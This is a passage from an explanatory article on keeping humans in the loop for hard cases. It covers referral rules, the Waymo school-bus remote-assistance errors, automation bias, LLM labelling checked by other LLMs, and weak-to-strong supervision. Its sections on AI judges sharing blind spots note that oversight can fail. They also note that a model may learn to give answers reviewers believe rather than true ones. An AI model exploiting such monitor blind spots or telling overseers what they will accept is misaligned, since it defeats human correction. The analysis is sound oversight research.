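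If only 1 case in 10,000 is rare, the same changes in the error rates prevent 0.1 rare errors and still cause about 20 common ones. Each rare error would have to do 200 times as much harm as a common one for the benefit to equal the harm. For very rare dangers, developers therefore need to add almost no common errors. Mixing random cases with the hard ones, as Xia and colleagues did in their navigation experiment, can help.

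## What happens when a person decides the hard cases in operation?

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and have people decide its hardest cases while the system is in use. This avoids making the model worse on common cases.

### Chow's rule

The usual way to do this is the reject option, which Varshney and Alemzadeh counted as a form of "safe fail". The classic rule for when to use it takes its name from the computer scientist C. K. Chow. Suppose that an error costs 1 and a referral costs $d$. If the model has a chance $e(x)$ of being wrong about case $x$, letting it answer costs $e(x)$ on average. The system should therefore refer the case when

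$$e(x) > d$$

With $d = 0.05$, one error counts as much as 20 referrals. If the model gives its answer a 97% probability of being correct, the estimated chance of error is 3%, which is below $d$, so the model answers. If the probability is only 90%, a person decides.

The table applies this rule to 1,000 cases, assuming that the model's estimates are correct.

| Kind of case | Number | Chance of error | Cost if the model answers | Cost if a person answers |
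|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | 1% | 8 | 40 |
| Fairly clear | 150 | 4% | 6 | 7.5 |
| Doubtful | 50 | 20% | 10 | 2.5 |

If the model answers everything, the total cost is 24. Referring the 50 doubtful cases to a person reduces it to 16.5, the lowest available. Also referring the fairly clear cases raises it to 18, and referring everything raises it to 50.

The cost of a referral, $d$, has to include the person's mistakes as well as their time. If the person's time is worth 0.02 per case and they get 3% of the referred cases wrong, $d$ is 0.05. If they get 10% wrong, $d$ is 0.12, and the system should refer far fewer cases.

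When some errors do more harm than others, the system should refer a case if even the model's best answer has a higher expected loss than a referral. Suppose the loss is 100 for a missed disease, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a referral. If the chance of disease is $p$, the expected loss is $100p$ for answering "no" and $1-p$ for answering "yes". Both exceed 0.5 when $p$ is between 0.5% and 50%, so the system should refer every patient in that range. For example, a patient with a 2% chance of disease goes to a doctor, even though the answer "no" is 98% likely to be correct.

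### Confidence without data

Chow's rule works only if the model's estimates of its own errors are right. Those estimates are doubtful where the model had no training examples, which is why Varshney recommended a manual check of every rare combination of features. But with many features, almost every case has a rare combination. Twenty yes-or-no features can combine in about a million ways. If all combinations were equally likely, 100,000 training cases would cover fewer than 10% of them, and people would have to check more than 90% of new cases. Real features tend to occur together, so the true share would be lower, but developers still need a way to tell unfamiliar cases from those that differ only in trivial details.

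Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, propose referring cases according to epistemic uncertainty alone. They measure it by the regret, the avoidable part of the expected loss:

$$E(x,D) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(y, H(x,D)) - \ell(y, h(x,\theta))\right]$$

Here $D$ is the training data, $H(x,D)$ is the model's answer, and $\ell$ is the loss when the true outcome is $y$. The unknown true relation between inputs and outcomes is $\theta$, and $h(x,\theta)$ is the best answer for someone who knows it. The average covers every relation still plausible after training, weighted by its probability. The system refers the case if $E$ exceeds a chosen threshold $\delta$.

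Suppose a model gives two skin lesions a 50% chance of being malignant. Its training data included hundreds of lesions like the first, half of them malignant, but hardly any like the second. For lesions like the second, two malignancy rates are equally plausible, 90% and 10%. By the model's estimates, its answer has a 50% chance of being wrong for either lesion. For the first, even the best possible answer would be wrong half the time, so the regret is zero. For the second, someone who knew the true rate would be wrong only 10% of the time, so the regret is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Chow's rule treats the two lesions alike, while the epistemic rule refers only the second to a person.

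In Franc and Paplham's example, inputs cluster around 0 and outcomes scatter around a straight line with variance $0.1 + 0.04(x+8)^2$, which is 2.66 at $x = 0$ but only 0.74 at $x = -4$. With squared error as the loss and a referral cost of 1, the classic rule lets the model answer only when $x$ is between about −12.7 and −3.3. Fewer than 1 input in 1,000 falls in that range, so a training set of ten examples almost certainly contains none from it. If developers treated the fitted line as correct, the model would answer only in that range. The epistemic rule instead lets it answer near the training examples and refers cases far from them.

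But the epistemic rule never refers the first lesion to a person, even though the model is wrong half the time on such cases. That is sensible if the person would see only the same photograph. If a doctor could take a tissue sample, the system should instead use the total expected loss, which includes both kinds of uncertainty. Franc and Paplham also describe this alternative.

The calculated regret also depends on the developers' assumptions. The example assumes that the true relation is a straight line. If the relation curves sharply where there are no data, the calculated regret could be low even where the model's predictions are badly wrong. Referring cases to a person when epistemic uncertainty is high therefore does not remove the problem of unknown unknowns.

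### Learning to defer

Chow's rule charges the same price for every referral, although people are better at some cases than others. Learning to defer replaces the fixed price with an estimate of how likely the person is to be wrong about the particular case. If the model's chance of error is $m(x)$, the person's is $h(x)$ and the person's time costs $c$, the system refers the case when

$$m(x) > h(x) + c$$

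The table compares the two rules, with $d = 0.05$ for Chow's rule and $c = 0.02$ for learning to defer.

| Case | Model's chance of error | Person's chance of error | Chow's rule | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred scan | 30% | 35% | Refer | Model answers |
| Unusual anatomy | 8% | 1% | Refer | Refer |
| New type of implant | 4% | 0.5% | Model answers | Refer |

Learning to defer assigns the implant case to the person, even though the model is fairly confident, because the person is even more likely to be right. It leaves the blurred scan to the model because the person would probably do slightly worse. But an error rate of 30% is unacceptable, and the safest option is to take another scan. Neither rule can select this option unless the developers include it as a possible action.

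To train such a system, developers need cases for which they have both the correct answer and the person's answer. They can train one model to answer and another to predict when the person will be wrong, or train the answering model and the referral rule together to minimise

$$L = (1-r)\,\ell_{model} + r\,(\ell_{person} + c)$$

where $r$ is 1 if the system refers the case and 0 if it does not. Joint training lets the model concentrate on the cases it will keep. But it may then do worse than an ordinary model on the cases it normally refers, which is dangerous if nobody is available to take them.

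Rare cases also make it hard to estimate how often the person is wrong. If a radiologist has judged ten examples of a rare finding and made one mistake, the 95% confidence interval for their error rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. That range is too wide to show whether the system should rely on the radiologist or the model. The error rate may also change when another radiologist takes over or when true cases become so rare that people start to miss them.

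Referral does little good if the cases that are hard for the model are also hard for people, as with the skin lesions in Cino and colleagues' study. Even when a referral rule identifies such cases correctly, there may be nobody suitable to send them to.

### Setting the number of readers

A model's score can also determine how many people examine a case. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of mammography screening, an AI risk score set how many radiologists read each scan. The trial tested how to allocate human readings, not labelling for training.

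To judge such a scheme, researchers need to know how many cancers it detects, how many are diagnosed between screenings, and how many readings it requires. The number detected is not enough by itself, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the patient. Cancers diagnosed between screenings include those that the radiologists missed, but others may have started growing only after the scan.

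An invented example shows how the number of readings and the number of cancers found can move in different directions. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, of whom 600 have cancer, and two radiologists read every scan, for a total of 200,000 readings. If only the 10,000 women with the highest risk scores get two readings and everyone else gets one, the total falls by 45% to 110,000.

Suppose also that 480 of the 600 cancers are in the high-risk group, one radiologist catches 75% of cancers, and two together catch 85%. With two readings for everyone, the programme finds 510 cancers. Under the new scheme, it finds 498, with 408 in the high-risk group and 90 in the other.

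Those catch rates may change, however, because the scheme changes how often radiologists see cancer. In the high-risk group, 4.8% of women have cancer, compared with 0.6% overall. If this makes the two radiologists more alert and they catch 90%, the programme finds 522 cancers, more than before. But only about 0.13% of women in the other group have cancer. If the single readers catch only 65% there, the total falls back to 510. Researchers can't calculate in advance which change will be larger, so there is good reason to run a randomised trial.

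### A wrong answer about a school bus

Waymo's driverless cars can request advice from a person elsewhere, an arrangement called remote assistance. The person answers a question but does not drive the car. US investigators have described one case in which the answer was wrong.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of an undivided road. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended, so Texas law required drivers to stop. The car stopped before any other vehicle did and sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

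This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. The report confirms that the agent gave a wrong answer but does not explain why. Four other vehicles had already passed the bus when the agent replied, which might have made the bus look inactive, but this is a guess. When the report came out in March 2026, the NTSB had not determined the probable cause.

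The car had correctly stopped and sent a query about the right feature of the scene. Referring the decision to a person made the outcome worse in this case, because the car would have complied with the law by waiting until the bus folded its stop arms.

Other violations had a different cause, which Waymo described in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The cars had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars then stopped or slowed for a school bus but drove on because the system misclassified them as blocking it or another priority vehicle. Waymo installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and later recalled 3,067 vehicles.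 It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

The local school district, Austin ISD, had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo's letter of 5 November, which said software updates were in place. In one, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The fix did not reach every car until 17 November, so some of the cars involved may not have had it yet. But the remote agent's mistake came almost two months after the rollout ended. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB is also investigating an incident on 25 March 2026.

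Extra testing with school buses did not end the violations either, according to a district official quoted in School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour session, and Waymo brought two cars. The official said there were "another two or three violations" afterwards. The federal documents do not confirm his account, and the recall report describes only software changes, so it is unclear how much data Waymo collected at the session or whether it used any of it for retraining.

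On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the school summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it. To calculate a violation rate, investigators also need to know how often the cars encountered a stopped school bus, a number NHTSA requested from Waymo in December 2025 in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

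In the same letter, NHTSA asked what part remote assistance played at stopped school buses, and what criteria the system or a remote worker used to decide that a car could proceed. NHTSA sent the letter more than a month before the agent in Michigan gave the wrong answer. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet has since reported that a Senate investigation raised concerns about remote assistance across the driverless-car industry.

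### Time to answer and too many questions

In Austin, the car had already stopped, so the agent had some time to answer. A moving car often can't wait for an answer, because at 35 miles per hour, the speed limit on that street, it travels about 156 metres in ten seconds. Remote assistance can therefore help only if the car detects the problem early or can stop safely first.

Stopping can also create problems, because a stationary car can block a bus or an ambulance. Waymo's feature for getting out of the way of such vehicles was meant to reduce these problems, but it caused the fault that led to the recall. The safest thing to do while waiting for a person depends on the situation, and a system that is unsure about the situation can also choose the wrong way to wait.

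The wait also depends on how many other cases need an answer. Suppose that one agent can handle $\mu$ questions a minute and that $\lambda$ arrive. If the arrival times and the handling times are both random, a standard result in queueing theory gives the average time from question to answer as

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

If an agent can handle two questions a minute and one arrives per minute, the average time from a question's arrival to its answer is one minute. That average rises to five minutes when 1.8 questions arrive per minute and to 20 minutes when 1.95 arrive. If more than two arrive per minute, the queue keeps growing.

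Many cases often need human review at the same time. A power cut can switch off hundreds of traffic lights, and every driverless car in the area may then need human help. A new scanner can make every image in a hospital unlike those the model was trained on. A company that hires only enough people for an average day will have too few on the days when its model is least reliable.

Chow's rule does not account for this, because it treats the penalty for a referral, $d$, as fixed. When the queue is long, each new referral delays all the others, so it does more harm. Developers could raise $d$ when the queue grows, but the model would then decide more cases alone in conditions it wasn't trained on. They could instead stop accepting new work, for instance by keeping cars off the road until the lights come back on. That costs money but doesn't rely on the model deciding correctly.

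### Agreeing with the machine

A person who sees the model's suggestion may accept it without checking it properly, which researchers call over-reliance or automation bias. This does the most harm in referred cases, because the system refers those the model is likely to get wrong.

Suppose a model would be wrong on 200 of 1,000 referred cases, and a person working alone would be wrong on 100. If the person adopts the model's answer without checking in half of the cases, chosen regardless of difficulty, the expected number of errors is

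$$0.5 \times 200 + 0.5 \times 100 = 150$$

Referral loses half its benefit, although the person is as skilled as before. The company still pays for 1,000 human decisions and records each one as approved by a person.

Developers can hide the model's answer until the person has given their own. This keeps the two judgements separate, but it also withholds information that could help, such as a small shadow on a scan that the model detected but the person would overlook. As a compromise, developers can then show the model's answer and let the person reconsider. This takes longer, so it suits a hospital better than a moving car.

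Even without a suggested answer, the system's question can narrow what a person looks at. The agent in Michigan had to say whether a school bus had active signals, which is a slightly different question from whether the car could safely pass. People answer a narrow question faster and more consistently, but it can draw their attention away from a danger it doesn't mention.

A system can also rely too heavily on the person. In Austin, a single wrong "No" was enough for the car to proceed. Developers could require more evidence for a risky action than for a safe one. For example, one agent could tell a car to wait, but two would have to agree before it passed a stopped bus. As with labelling, though, a second opinion helps less when an unclear video is likely to mislead both people.

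### Training on the referred cases

Referred cases are attractive as training data because the model found them difficult and a person has already answered them, but they leave out every case on which the model was confident. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which earlier decisions determine which cases receive a label.

Suppose a model handles 100,000 cases and refers 1,000 of them to a person. Its own answers would have been wrong on 200 of the referred cases, and they are wrong on 990 (1%) of the other 99,000. Even if the person answers every referred case correctly, those answers correct only 200 of the 1,190 errors. After the developers retrain the model on the referred cases, it may refer fewer cases and look much better while the 990 confident errors remain. A falling referral rate is therefore weak evidence that a system is becoming safer.

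The human answers can also be wrong without anyone finding out. If a radiologist suspects cancer, a biopsy shows whether the suspicion was right. If the radiologist sees nothing, there is usually no biopsy, and the scan is recorded as healthy. Suppose 100 referred scans show cancer and the radiologist misses 30. Unless those cancers appear later and somebody corrects the record, retraining teaches the model that all 30 scans are healthy. The model then learns to repeat the radiologist's errors and may stop referring similar scans.

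The bus in Austin had external cameras that filmed vehicles passing its stop arms, so investigators had evidence that did not depend on the remote agent's answer. A company that used remote agents' answers as labels without checking them against such evidence could label an image of an active school bus as inactive.

To find the confident errors, developers also need people to label a small random sample of the cases that the model would normally decide itself. A 1% sample of the 99,000 would contain about ten errors, which gives only a rough estimate of the total, with a 95% interval of about 480 to 1,840. These checks are not enough to find mistakes that the labellers make too, so developers also need later evidence, such as a biopsy or a cancer diagnosed between screenings.

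## Can AI systems do the labelling instead?

A large language model can label a text or a photograph for a fraction of a cent, so developers can give it most of the labelling and save human judgement for the cases it is likely to get wrong. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. A language model labels every case.
2. The same model or another one, acting as a checker, estimates the chance that each label is wrong.
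3. People review the labels with the highest estimates, up to the budget, and correct any errors.

The developers then train a smaller model on the mixture of human and AI labels. As in active learning, the results depend on the score used to choose which examples people label.

### The ACT study

In *ACT as Human*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this procedure on six collections of images and text. In the main experiments, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, labelled the data and then checked its own labels. Humans reviewed as many labels as GPT-4o had got wrong, which is just enough to correct every error if the checker finds them all. Lin and colleagues assumed that the human labels were correct.

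The table shows the final model's accuracy after training on human labels, AI labels, and AI labels with human review. The missed errors column is derived from the reported number of unnecessary reviews, because each review of a correct label left one wrong label in the data.

| Collection | Labels people reviewed | AI errors missed | Human labels | AI labels | AI labels with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
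| Everyday objects | 12% | 49% | 88.7 | 81.6 | 88.0 |
| Clothing | 22% | 49% | 93.0 | 82.9 | 89.7 |
| Car models | 10% | 76% | 87.9 | 83.7 | 86.2 |
| Emotion in tweets | 18% | 52% | 81.8 | 79.0 | 81.4 |
| Irony in tweets | 34% | 61% | 70.2 | 60.7 | 68.5 |
| Yes-or-no questions on medical scans | 30% | 43% | 67.8 | 61.0 | 67.7 |

In five of the six collections, the final model came within 2 points of one trained entirely on human labels. Lin and colleagues estimated a cost of $600 instead of $4,000 for 50,000 photographs of everyday objects. But GPT-4o mislabelled about a third of the irony and scan questions, where random guessing would mislabel half. Newer models would probably make fewer errors.

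The checker also missed 43% to 76% of the errors. Training can tolerate many scattered wrong labels, which helps explain why the final models did well anyway. But the tiny gap on medical scans is weak evidence, because the test had only 262 questions, so each answer changes the score by almost 0.4 points.

Lin and colleagues also adjusted the training loss to account for the AI labels that nobody reviewed:

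$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ell_i^{AI} + \left(\ell_i^{human} - \ell_i^{AI}\right)\frac{\delta_i}{\pi_i}\right]$$

Here $\ell_i^{AI}$ and $\ell_i^{human}$ are the losses on case $i$ with the AI's label and the human label, $\pi_i$ is the chance that a person reviews the case, and $\delta_i$ is 1 if someone reviews it and 0 otherwise. As in the earlier correction for error rates, dividing by $\pi_i$ gives more weight to reviewed cases that were unlikely to be reviewed. On average, the loss then equals what it would be if people had labelled every case.

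This guarantee requires every case to have some chance of review. When the researchers made that chance proportional to the estimated error, the huge weights on a few cases ruined the training, and accuracy on car models fell to 11.5%. They recommend reviewing exactly the cases whose estimated error is above a threshold, which trains much better models but gives up the guarantee.

### Rare in the data but familiar to the labeller

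Two further tests used collections in which some classes were much rarer than others. The first collection had products in 20 similar sports and travel categories, the largest 27 times the size of the smallest. Accuracy was 91.5% with human labels and 90.1% with reviewed AI labels. The second was a version of the everyday objects collection in which the most common class was 100 times as frequent as the rarest. Accuracy was 70.3% with human labels and 68.3% with reviewed AI labels. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was only 0.005 lower with reviewed AI labels in the first test and 0.015 lower in the second.

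These small gaps do not show that the procedure is safe for rare, harmful cases. If a dangerous kind of example made up 1% of the test, a model could get every one wrong and lose only one point. Both gaps are also no larger than the typical variation in the scores, so the true differences could be zero or twice as large.

The rare objects were also rare only in that collection. It contains ordinary things such as trucks and frogs, and GPT-4o's training data presumably included vast numbers of them. But an unfamiliar type of medical implant or a threat in newly invented slang may be rare in the labelling model's training data too.

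### When the checker has the same blind spot

Having people review only the labels that a model flags as doubtful works only if the model flags the wrong ones. For example, one language model might label 100,000 posts as threats or harmless. A second model then estimates the chance that each label is wrong, and people review every label for which the estimate is at least 10%.

| Kind of post | Number | Wrong AI labels | Checker's estimate of error | Posts reviewed | Wrong labels left |
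|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | 95,000 | 0 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Angry but harmless | 4,000 | 1,000 | 30% | 4,000 | 0 |
| Openly worded threats | 900 | 50 | 10% | 900 | 0 |
| Threats in new slang | 100 | 100 | 1% | 0 | 100 |

People correct 1,050 of the 1,150 errors, and 99.9% of the final labels are right. But all 100 threats in slang enter the training data labelled as harmless, because neither model recognises the slang. A filter trained on these labels learns to pass such threats. If the developers label their test data in the same way, they will count those misses as correct answers.

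A random audit might reveal the problem, but only if the people doing it see a threat in slang and recognise it. If they check 1% of the 95,100 unreviewed posts, they will see one such threat on average, and there is a 37% chance that they see none.

Several studies suggest that language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, although random errors would match only a third of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

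For yes-or-no labels, two wrong answers always match, so what matters is how often both models are wrong on the same case. If each is wrong on a share $q$ of cases and the correlation between their errors is $r$, both are wrong on a share

$$q^2 + r\,q(1-q)$$

With $q = 0.05$ and independent errors, the second model shares only 5% of the first one's errors and could catch the other 95%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. If labelling errors were as strongly correlated, the second model would share 78% of the first one's errors and could catch only 22%. Among human forecasters, the paper puts the usual correlation at 0.1 to 0.3. At a correlation of 0.2, a second labeller could catch 76% of the first one's errors.

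Forecasts may exaggerate the problem, because an unexpected event makes even good forecasters err in the same direction. The human figures also come from earlier research. Still, a second AI model is not the same as an independent opinion.

In the ACT study, using a different model as the checker helped only a little. On the medical scans, GPT-4o found 160 of its own 283 errors, the best alternative found 170, and the other four found fewer than 160. Lin and colleagues recommend using the most accurate model as the labeller and the second most accurate as the checker. But Kim and colleagues found that accurate models make especially similar errors, so a somewhat less accurate checker that makes different errors might sometimes be better.

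### Experts, written policies and AI judges

Developers face a similar problem when they train language models to handle borderline requests safely, such as a question about poisons that could come from a novelist or a murderer. They can write a policy, have experts label difficult examples under it, and use a language model as a judge to apply the policy to many more answers. They then use the experts' labels mainly to clarify the policy and measure how often the judge is wrong.

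An AI judge tends to favour models that resemble it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to mark other models' answers without showing them the correct ones. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges favoured models whose errors were similar to their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

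Kim and colleagues explain one way an AI judge can mislabel answers. If the judge would give a particular wrong answer itself, it marks that answer as correct when another model gives it. They advise developers to check each combination of judge and model against known answers.

For rare harms, this check needs many expert labels. Suppose a judge marks 1.5% of a model's answers as harmful. Experts have found that it catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 harmless ones, or 1%. If $o$ is the share it flags, $s$ the share of harmful answers it catches and $f$ the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags, the true share of harmful answers is

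$$\frac{o - f}{s - f} = \frac{0.015 - 0.01}{0.80 - 0.01} \approx 0.6\%$$

But ten errors in 1,000 are compatible with a false-alarm rate from about 0.5% to 1.8%. So even after experts have labelled 1,000 harmless answers, the true share of harmful answers could be anywhere from zero to 1.3%.

AI systems may have a greater advantage in writing examples than in judging them. Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024), in *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, gave human participants and GPT-3.5 examples of confident errors by smaller language models. Both had to explain the errors, guess what else might fool the model, and write new labelled examples for retraining. GPT-3.5's examples reduced confident errors by 22%, compared with 16% for the human examples, and cost less than a tenth as much. People did better on some tasks that were more familiar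 to them. All of these models are now old, and the experiment did not test expert labellers or real dangers.

### Learning hard cases from easy labels

Some cases are too difficult for people to label reliably even with plenty of time. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, cite evidence that people who have or are studying for a PhD get as many as 40% of some specialised physics problems wrong. They asked whether a model could learn to answer hard questions from correct labels on easy ones.

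They trained one copy of a model on easy questions and another on hard ones, gave a third no training examples, and tested all three on hard questions. They then calculated how much of the benefit of hard labels the easy labels had provided:

$$\text{supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{untrained}}{\text{hard} - \text{untrained}}$$

If the untrained model scores 50%, the one trained on hard questions scores 60%, and the one trained on easy questions scores 58%, the easy labels recover 80% of the gap. In most of the experiments, which covered science, mathematics and general knowledge, the figure was between 70% and 100%. In some experiments, "training" meant showing the model only eight or ten worked examples before each question.

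When a hard label cost twice as much as an easy one, spending a fixed budget on easy labels usually gave better results on hard college questions than spending it on hard labels. Easy labels also gave better results when 10% of them were wrong and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

This is probably because the model had already learned much of the necessary science from its original training data, and the examples only prompted it to use that knowledge. Easy labels can't help in this way if the model never learned it. Easy labels also became less useful as the difference in difficulty grew. For college questions, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade ones 57%.

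Later tests were less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty by how thousands of language models had performed on each question. They used the Rasch model from educational testing, in which a model with ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $\beta$ correctly with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

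A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% probability of answering correctly, and one whose ability is 2 units higher has an 88% probability. Kordi and colleagues sorted each of six collections of questions into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. Training usually helped most on neighbouring levels. When the difference in difficulty was large, training sometimes made models perform worse than they had without it. Training on the hardest questions often failed to help with easy ones.

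Kordi and colleagues compared each trained model with the untrained one, while Hase and colleagues measured how close training on easy labels came to training on hard ones. Easy labels can give 90% of the improvement that hard labels give and still add little, if hard labels add little too. The training method may also matter. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on easy problems improved results on hard ones with every method except ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the method Kordi and colleagues used. But training gave almost no benefit when the same procedure appeared in a different form, and sometimes made results worse.

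Kordi and colleagues also found that questions people consider hard are often not hard for models. Most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, correlated only weakly or even negatively with difficulty for models. Developers who pay experts to label what experts find difficult may therefore miss many of a model's weaknesses. The safest choice is to label and test on cases across the whole range of difficulty.

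### Learning from a weaker labeller

In weak-to-strong generalisation, which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, a stronger model learns from the imperfect labels of a weaker one. The weaker model stands in for people who supervise a system more capable than themselves. Goel and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The average accuracies were:

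| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Stronger model before training | 75.1% |
| Weaker model, which supplied the labels | 79.2% |
| Stronger model after training on those labels | 82.5% |
| Stronger model after training on correct labels | 86.3% |

The weaker model was more accurate at first because it had already been trained on the task. The stronger model then overtook it by learning from its labels, gaining 7.4 points, or 66% of the 11.2 points it would have gained from correct labels. The stronger model closed only 46% of the gap between the weaker model's accuracy and the accuracy it would have reached with correct labels.

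The stronger model avoided some of its teacher's mistakes. It correctly answered 72% of the test questions that the teacher got wrong but a student trained on correct labels got right. It gained most on tasks where it and its teacher had made different mistakes. But across 130 language models, Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, which could reduce this benefit in future.

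Both lines of research are encouraging, but the researchers could measure success only because they knew the right answers. In dangerous cases that nobody can check, people's mistakes may also be more systematic than those of the weaker model. If every reviewer trusts the same misleading evidence, a model trained on their labels may learn to repeat their mistake.

Easy labels can't show whether a model has learned to give the true answer or the answer a careful reviewer would believe. On easy cases the two answers are the same, so both kinds of model fit the labels perfectly and get the same test score. They differ only where reviewers are wrong. To tell them apart, developers need difficult cases whose answers became known in some other way, such as scans of patients who later had a biopsy. Even a few dozen such cases could be more useful than thousands more easy labels, at least for testing.

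### Helping people to judge

An AI system can help human labellers rather than replace them, by finding relevant documents, checking calculations or suggesting answers. This works best where an answer is easier to check than to find. For example, a lawyer might take an hour to find the law that settles a case, but can read it in minutes once a model has pointed it out.

In the study of Colombian law, the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, but for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. A lawyer who could always recognise the right answer among the models' suggestions would therefore make far fewer mistakes than any single model. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, though, since the questions were multiple choice.

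The same results show why such help can mislead. A majority vote of the models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model. One reason is that the models share errors, and another may be that weaker models outvote better ones. On about 14% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer but the vote was wrong. To get these questions right, the lawyer would have to side with the minority, even though most of the models that were wrong usually agreed with one another. People who tend to accept a machine's suggestion would probably be even more likely to accept it when several machines agree.

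Developers can reduce this risk by having people answer before they see the models' answers, and by then showing them the evidence for each answer instead of the number of models that chose it. They can also compare people working alone, the AI system alone, and the two together on cases with known answers. If people using the AI system do no better than the system alone, their review adds cost without making the labels more accurate. A hospital could run this comparison on old scans, but only for diseases it can already diagnose in some other way.
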